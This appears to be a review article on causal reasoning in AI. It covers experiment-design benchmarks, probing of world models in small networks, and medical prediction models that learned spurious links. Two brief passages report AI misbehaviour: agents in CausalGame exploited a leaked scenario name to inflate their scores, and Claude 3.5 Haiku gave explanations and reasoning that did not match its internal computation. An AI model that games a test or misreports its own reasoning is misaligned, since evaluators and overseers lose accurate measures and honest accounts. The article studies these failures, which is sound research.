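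GPT-5.4, the strongest language model on most of these measures, reproduced every result, old and new, in 34% of problems when it was given the order in which the variables could affect each other, and in 29% when it wasn't. A conventional program that searches for rules fitting the tables scored 60% with the order and 54% without it. Without the order, GPT-5.4 found most of the individual connections, but its whole causal graph was correct in only 28% of its usable answers.

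Writing a complete set of rules takes much more work than judging one clean experiment per variable, and Batzoglou did not let the language models use tools. Some of the errors may not be failures of reasoning. When the search program knew the order, it fitted the original tables in 98% of problems but often made wrong predictions about new interventions, because different sets of rules can fit the same tables. A scientist in that position would run another experiment, which this test does not allow.

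### Data that mislead

*Causal Discovery Bench* uses systems in which every relevant variable is visible. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid some of the relevant variables. They asked 30 language models to design drones by dividing protection among seven components. After each test flight, the model learned how many drones had survived, but could inspect damage only on those that returned.

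In one group of games, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones that lose their antennas in bad weather are therefore more likely to return. A designer who sees damaged antennas on most of the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones easier to detect. This is selection bias, because whether a drone appears in the damage records depends on whether it survived.

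Each model had 200 drones to use in up to ten test flights before submitting a design for a fleet of 1,000. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 49% for submitting the initial design unchanged. The best possible designs would achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the game. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tested a design with antenna protection set to 5, and 70% of the drones survived. It then submitted a design with antenna protection set to 10. Three AI judges also scored the models' explanations. On each of the three criteria for causal reasoning, 87% to 92% of sessions scored zero.

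Some of the gap in survival may be due to chance. If a model splits its 200 drones into ten flights of 20, and a design's true survival rate is 75%, the rate on a single flight will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The best possible designs were calculated from the hidden equations, which nobody could learn exactly from 200 drones, so the score of a good statistician with the same data would be a fairer comparison. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-5.5 among the newest.

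Some agents bypassed the experiment by using the name of the hidden scenario, which the simulator's interface leaked. This raised their survival rates by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak and report results from the repaired version.

### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more practical problem. A greenhouse, data centre or other system has started to underperform, and the model has 15 experiments to find a repair among about 25 controls. The names are realistic, but the test assigns causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much. Some controls only relieve a symptom. In some systems, one control improves the reported outcome but not the true one. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair found by searching the system's hidden model.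 For full credit, the AI model must also explain the cause.

GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available parameters scored below 4%. Small differences between models mean little, because the main comparison used only 54 systems and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% on three runs of the same test.

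The experiment records show that models nearly always recommended a working repair if they tried one, but often never tried one. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of cases but tried a working repair in only 50%. GPT-6 models most often missed a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults.

Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results. In the standard test, a model saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could also analyse stored data with code. When given the whole conversation instead, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit 56% of the time, up from 41%.

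As in *Causal Discovery Bench*, a simple procedure did well. It ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the outcome, tested them, and found a working repair in 51% of cases. GPT-6 Astra found one in 53% of cases, though it was better at explaining the cause. Correlations are useful for choosing what to test first, even when they don't reliably show which action will work.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test, in which the question specifies the effect or decision to investigate. The ranking changed completely. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, while GPT-6 Astra never scored above 77%. A limit of four turns may explain some of this, since models that wrote code used up turns doing so. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can be good at answering a well-posed causal question and almost useless at finding what is wrong with a failing system.

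### Causes that work only in combination

Child psychologists have a simpler test of the same skill. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. *Imitation versus Innovation* explains that the machine and the word are both new, so neither children nor language models can easily rely on what other people have told them.

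With three objects there are eleven possible rules, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). Under seven, a single blicket is enough to light the machine, and trying each object by itself will distinguish these rules from each other. Under the other four, trying objects one at a time never lights the machine, so someone who never tries two together will conclude that there are no blickets.

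*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes studies in which children explored the machine freely. The researchers then gave language models, including Google's PaLM and LaMDA, a written account of what the children had done and seen. The models struggled to work out which objects were blickets. Since they had not chosen the trials, this was a failure to interpret evidence. These models are now several generations old. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) set up the task for other kinds of AI, including systems that learn by trial and error.

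Later studies let language models choose their own tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that the models reliably discovered rules requiring one blicket but failed on rules requiring a combination. Adults show a similar bias toward single causes, while young children explore with fewer preconceptions. The bias is understandable, because in everyday life one switch usually turns on one light, but it stops an experimenter from testing the combinations that would reveal the rule.

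Language models no longer all show this bias. *ACED* includes systems in which two controls work mainly as a pair. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 50%, and Claude Opus 5.5 3%.

### Games with unstated rules

The most dramatic improvement in 2026 came on the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games. Each game gives the player a grid of coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to act to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

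The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing for the first time:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a score of 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Trying everything is therefore a poor strategy, but a system can think for any length of time between actions.

In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, up from a previous record of 7.8%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that it took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and wrote down the games' mechanics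 as logical rules. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with a similar special setup.

Scores depend heavily on the setup. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Forgetting therefore explains some of the low scores earlier in the year, as it did in *ACED*, and it can lower a system's score even when its experiments are well designed.

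Practice may also have contributed. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and The Decoder notes that it improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Later models had the same opportunity to practise, but they still had to work out the rules of private games they had not seen. A near-perfect score is therefore strong evidence that they can learn by acting, though weaker evidence that they can do so in settings unlike these games.

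### Experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on real research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code. This separates skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

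Twenty-four experts attempted the eight tasks, with at least two on each, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt on each task. If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and the expert needed 40, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

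The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

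These habits matter less when the aim is a high score. If new training data raise the score by 3 points and a new training schedule lowers it by 1, a researcher who makes both changes together sees a gain of 2 points and keeps both, without learning that the new schedule hurt the score. Someone looking for the direct causes of the score would have to test each change separately.

Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tested, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so it is not known whether they would have done better.

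### Why the results differ

The tests ask for different things, and they differ in how much help the system gets along the way.

| Test | What the system must produce | Feedback on progress | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Discovery Bench | The direct causes of an outcome and their effects | None until it submits | Large |
| CausalGame | A drone design and an explanation | Survival rate of each batch | Large |
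| ACED repair task | A repair and an explanation | A reported outcome that can be misleading | Moderate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions that complete each level | It sees when a level ends | Small |
| TasteVal | The best possible result on a research task | A reliable score | Small |

The best results come mainly from tests where the system can see whether it is succeeding and where chance has little effect. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the same actions produce the same result, so one try can show what an action does in a given situation. *TasteVal* provides a quick and accurate score. A system can make a lot of progress on either test by trying something sensible and keeping what works. In the *ACED* repair task, the same approach can lead to a treatment that improves the reported outcome but leaves the fault in place.

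That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra got every system on *Causal Discovery Bench*'s panel right with no feedback on its answers. Those systems required one kind of experiment, repeated for each variable. Many *ACED* systems also required the right dose or combination. Fifteen experiments are far too few to try every possibility among 25 controls, since testing every pair once would take 300.

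Scores vary at least as much between models as between tests. They ranged from 2 to 15 on the same 15 systems and from 0% to 43% on the same *ACED* repairs, so an average over the models would describe hardly any of them. Price and brand are also poor predictors of performance, since Gemini 3.8 Flash beat every more expensive "pro" model on the panel.

General statements about what AI can do are therefore hard to defend here. GPT-6 Astra's results refute the claim that language models cannot design a controlled experiment, but they don't show that other models can, or that GPT-6 Astra would find two faults in a failing greenhouse. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than experts in AI research but fully solved only about one in six *ACED* repairs. A factory that wants an AI system to diagnose its machines would have to test that model, with the tools and memory it will have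 in use, on faults like the ones it will face.

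## Evidence from inside trained models

The tests and proofs described so far rely on a system's answers or actions, which don't show how the system produces them. Researchers have two main methods for finding out what a network has learned and how the network uses it.

One way to study a trained network is to read its internal activity. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. A successful probe shows only that the activations are associated with the fact, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's output changes to match.

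The other method is to give the network a little new data and study how it fills in the rest. A few data points always fit many rules, so the rule the network settles on reveals its assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias.

Most of this work uses small networks trained on simple worlds, because there the researchers know the true rules.

### A board that nobody described

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which change with every move.

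Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on move lists from 20 million games of Othello, played with random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 labels, such as "E6", and the model received no rules or description of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games the model had never seen was still only 0.02%.

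They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while similar probes on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. Finally, they edited the activations so that the probe reported a different colour for one disc, which changed the set of legal moves. Measured against this new set, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the predictions weren't based on similar positions memorised in training.

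Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, which may have worked out part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, correctly identified just 75% of squares as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network instead recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for that was 99.6% accurate. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with 0.10 errors per position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

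The network used more than its representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably combined the board with simpler rules. An edit that changes the output shows that a representation matters, but the network may also use other rules.

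Researchers also disagree about how much a network must represent to have a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026), which extends this work to games with different rules, describes a working definition that requires only enough information to reconstruct the current state. By that standard, an internal representation of the board is a world model even if the network cannot predict what would happen next. The Othello network does somewhat more than this definition requires, because it updates its representation to reflect the flips that each move causes.

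### Good directions and a bad map

A network can give good directions without having learned the street map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which players drop discs into seven columns to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a world model. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, always makes a legal move when no column is full, which is more than 99% of the time if each column holds 1,000 discs.

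They then trained networks on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each route listed its start, its destination and directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

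To test whether the networks had learned a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues paired routes that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes, because the streets ahead are the same. Out of a perfect score of 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes scored 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

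The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. The resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors could not easily explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table shows how many routes were valid.

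| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The two networks trained on efficient routes had few wrong turns in their training data, and an occasional wrong turn was enough to make them fail. Random walks show what follows a bad turn as well as a good one, much as a randomised experiment shows what happens to patients whom a doctor would not have treated. The comparison between the networks is imperfect because the random-walk network also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network. But the network trained on varied routes had ten times as many as the shortest-route network and did no better, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

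### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, a probe identified the intersection correctly at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used this information, the researchers edited its activations so that they represented the taxi at a different corner near its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then gave the correct turn for the new corner. It never gave that turn without the edit, and gave it in 8% of cases when the edit used randomly chosen corners.

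They also tested whether the network represented streets. They activated the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a direction, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. This link between an action and its result is closer to a causal model than a list of locations would be.

A separate internal "compass" recorded the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set it to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi often failed to reach distant destinations.

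They trace most of the network's mistakes to losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with lists of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the pattern for the taxi's true intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network gives a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on long journeys when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. These mistakes are not random, which may be why the map drawn from the network's directions looked worse than one with random errors.

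The analysis also casts doubt on the test with pairs of routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs and found that the network had correctly located the shared corner in all of them, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. When they lengthened the continuations, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still located the starting corner correctly in 99.8% of cases.

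As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position after every move, which raised the success rate in their version of the detour test from 63% to 72%. The modest gain supports their explanation, but many attempts still failed, either because the correction was imperfect or because the network had other problems too.

The defence of the map applies only to the random-walk network. In the networks trained on shortest routes and varied routes, the same kind of probe could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively. Both networks had a working compass, which may be enough for ordinary journeys when combined with some knowledge of common turns. The original verdict therefore still looks right for these two networks, which were the best at finding short routes.

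A wrong turn can come from a bad map or from a good map read at the wrong place. The cause makes no difference to a passenger, but it matters to a developer because the remedies differ. A network without a map needs to learn the streets, while the random-walk network needs training in keeping track of its position on long journeys.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them:

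F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravitation also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

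They then used an "inductive bias probe" to test how a network learns, whereas the probes in the Othello studies read a network's activations. The researchers first chose a candidate world model. In the one for orbits, everything depends on the system's state, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then created many small datasets, each with an invented quantity that depends only on the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each.

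A network that organises orbits by their Newtonian state should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states, whatever invented quantity it is predicting. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 100 sets of 100 examples, comparing the network with a simple program that received the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

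Next, they trained the network to predict the force itself and used symbolic regression to describe its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The researchers ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the program that received the state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the search itself was capable of finding it.

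Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had many local rules instead of one law. The results fit that conclusion, but the strange formulas are not necessarily inside the network, because symbolic regression returns some formula for almost any set of numbers, including noisy ones. The method shows that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it does not show how the network produced them.

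Their results for Othello show that a network can do badly on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something useful. Here the invented quantity was a yes-or-no label for each board, so the network should have given the same label to different games that reached the same board. A network trained on Othello scored 0.70 for this, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. But when the researchers trained both to say which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained network was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, so Othello training had evidently taught the first network a lot about the board.

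Some of what the network learned about the board was simplified. When trained to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong one that had exactly the right legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require a network to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves, but the network then lacks that information when someone uses it for a different task.

### Why the force law was missing

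Two papers from 2026 dispute what the orbital result shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the test itself destroyed the physics the network had learned, because the inductive bias probe trains the network further and so changes its internal activity. When they repeated the experiment, this extra training made the network discard speed and distance and rely on quantities that stay constant, such as mass. When they instead left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern on unfamiliar orbits with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 for methods that altered the network.

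This weakens the claim that the original network had learned nothing about forces, but the inductive bias probe is still relevant in practice. Someone who wants to predict forces with an orbit model may well train it further on a few examples. If that training ruins the information about forces that the model already had, its predictions will be bad.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate a force from poor estimates of distance. But they measured the network's input layer, while Internò and colleagues studied its later processing, which might make up for some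 of the imprecision.

When Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training, what the network learned depended on how far back it could look. Given up to 100 earlier positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. Given only the last two, it represented the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for a moving object:

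next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to compute something like the acceleration, which for a planet is the gravitational force on it divided by its mass. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve and extend it. The curve-fitting network made better predictions because having many positions helps average out noise.

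Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore doesn't mean that the network has only arbitrary rules. An ellipse describes an undisturbed orbit compactly and accurately, which is enough to predict where Mars will be next year. But it is a poor guide to interventions. If a passing star suddenly changed a planet's velocity, the ellipse that fitted its earlier positions would no longer apply, whereas a rule based on force would need only two positions from after the disturbance to predict the new orbit.

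Newton's law isn't the only useful causal description. A network could represent that speeding up a planet widens its orbit without representing force, and testing for Newton's law alone would miss this.

### From small networks to language models

Results from networks trained only on Othello moves or planetary positions may not apply to a language model trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025 that have since been replaced. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The test therefore shows that the models failed to recognise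 where the law applied, though they may still have learned it.

Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Michael Lepori and others that language models can form a representation from the text in their prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it. A probe would still find the representation, which might make the model seem more capable than it is.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used an 18-layer model to develop a method for following a language model's processing step by step. The method breaks the model's activity into features, which are patterns that researchers can often match to a concept, and traces how these features affect each other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

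The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside the model, they found features for Texas, which connected to features for the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model was therefore using the intermediate step rather than only recalling a memorised answer, although the researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. A shortcut and a more structured method can coexist, as in late Othello games.

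The researchers also used edits to study planning. Before the model wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active. Suppressing them made the model end the line with "habit" instead.

In another case, the model's account of its method did not match what it had done. To add 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

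An explanation after the fact is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached a causal conclusion. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead. The researchers found the intermediate steps inside the model when it calculated the square root of 0.64, but they found no sign of a calculation when it wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to that answer.

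Researchers can miss a calculation that a model performed. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's processing, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. In 2025, a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Today's leading models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so conclusions about how a smaller, older model adds two numbers may not apply to them.

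The Dallas experiment also shows causation within the model, which doesn't establish that the model understands causation in the world. Texas doesn't cause Austin to be a capital the way a drug causes a recovery. A closer test would use a question like the hospital example. Researchers could look for activity representing the fact that severity influenced who got the treatment, edit it to represent doctors choosing patients at random, and see whether the model stopped adjusting for severity. If its answer changed from 17.5% to 25%, that would be good evidence that it had used a causal model to calculate the effect of treating everyone.

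## Medical prediction models that learned the wrong connection

Hospitals mostly judge a prediction model by how well it predicts, without examining its internals as researchers did with the taxi network. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such models generally enter treatment protocols because they predicted accurately in validation studies. These models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, or that something will happen to them, such as death within a month. They can do this well without any information about what a treatment does.

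Medical prediction models are usually scored by AUC, as in the study of retinas. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. Because these outcomes occurred under the care the patients received, the AUC doesn't measure how well the model predicts what would have happened under different care.

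### Why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

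Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Another method was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

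The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia was true of the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. In a causal graph, one path leads directly from asthma to death and raises the risk, while another passes through intensive care and lowers it. Under the hospitals' usual practice, the protective path had the larger effect.

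A low risk was therefore the right forecast for a patient with asthma who would get the usual care. But the researchers planned to use the forecasts to change that care. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. The models had estimated P(death | asthma), while the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(send home)). More records of the same kind would have helped little, because the adjustment formula requires a death rate for asthma patients treated at home, and the hospitals had sent few of them home.

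The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk, because the networks were trained on the same kind of records. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, a network might rate them as low risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

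That choice seemed to sacrifice accuracy for safety. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. The model adds up separate risk curves for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and people can inspect or redraw every curve. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, reports that the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, so a hospital could have had both accuracy and readability, at least on these records.

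The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

Another curve shows how a model can learn from doctors' habits. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney trouble, had not been measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would predict a lower risk for its patients even though their health had not changed.

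A readable model doesn't show which of its patterns are causal. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. A rule with the same fault that matched their expectations would have been much harder to catch.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia records described each patient using 46 features that people had chosen. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and a network may use any of them, including ones unrelated to the lungs.

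Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new X-rays from those two hospitals and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The Indiana test was an external validation, which uses data from places or times that played no part in a model's development.

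| Source of test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. The AUC measures how often the network ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In about 73% of these pairs in the combined data, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at the NIH. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all of those pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a program that ranked patients only by their hospital and had an AUC of 0.861.

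A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia network relied on this, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with the same total number of pneumonia cases. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the trained network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The large difference in disease rates raised the network's score on the two hospitals but gave no benefit in Indiana. The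 Indiana scores are less certain, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

The network did about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on Mount Sinai's alone, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it failed to read Indiana's. The 0.931 was misleading because a doctor at one hospital needs to know which of that hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the network had never told them apart as well as that figure suggested.

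Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether an X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

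Some clues work at every hospital but are of little use for diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It could then score well wherever the test images include treated patients, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

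### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. But in the training data, images of infected patients came from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which first appeared in 2020.

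DeGrave and colleagues built networks in the same way. Their positive images were 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negative images were 112,120 pre-pandemic X-rays from a single American hospital. They tested the networks on X-rays from Valencia in Spain, then trained networks on the Valencia X-rays and tested them on the first dataset.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
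|---|---|---|
| Published images and the American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the network's margin over guessing fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The result for Valencia surprised the researchers, who had expected data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts. But the Spanish positive and negative images still came from different collections, assembled at different times and partly at different hospitals.

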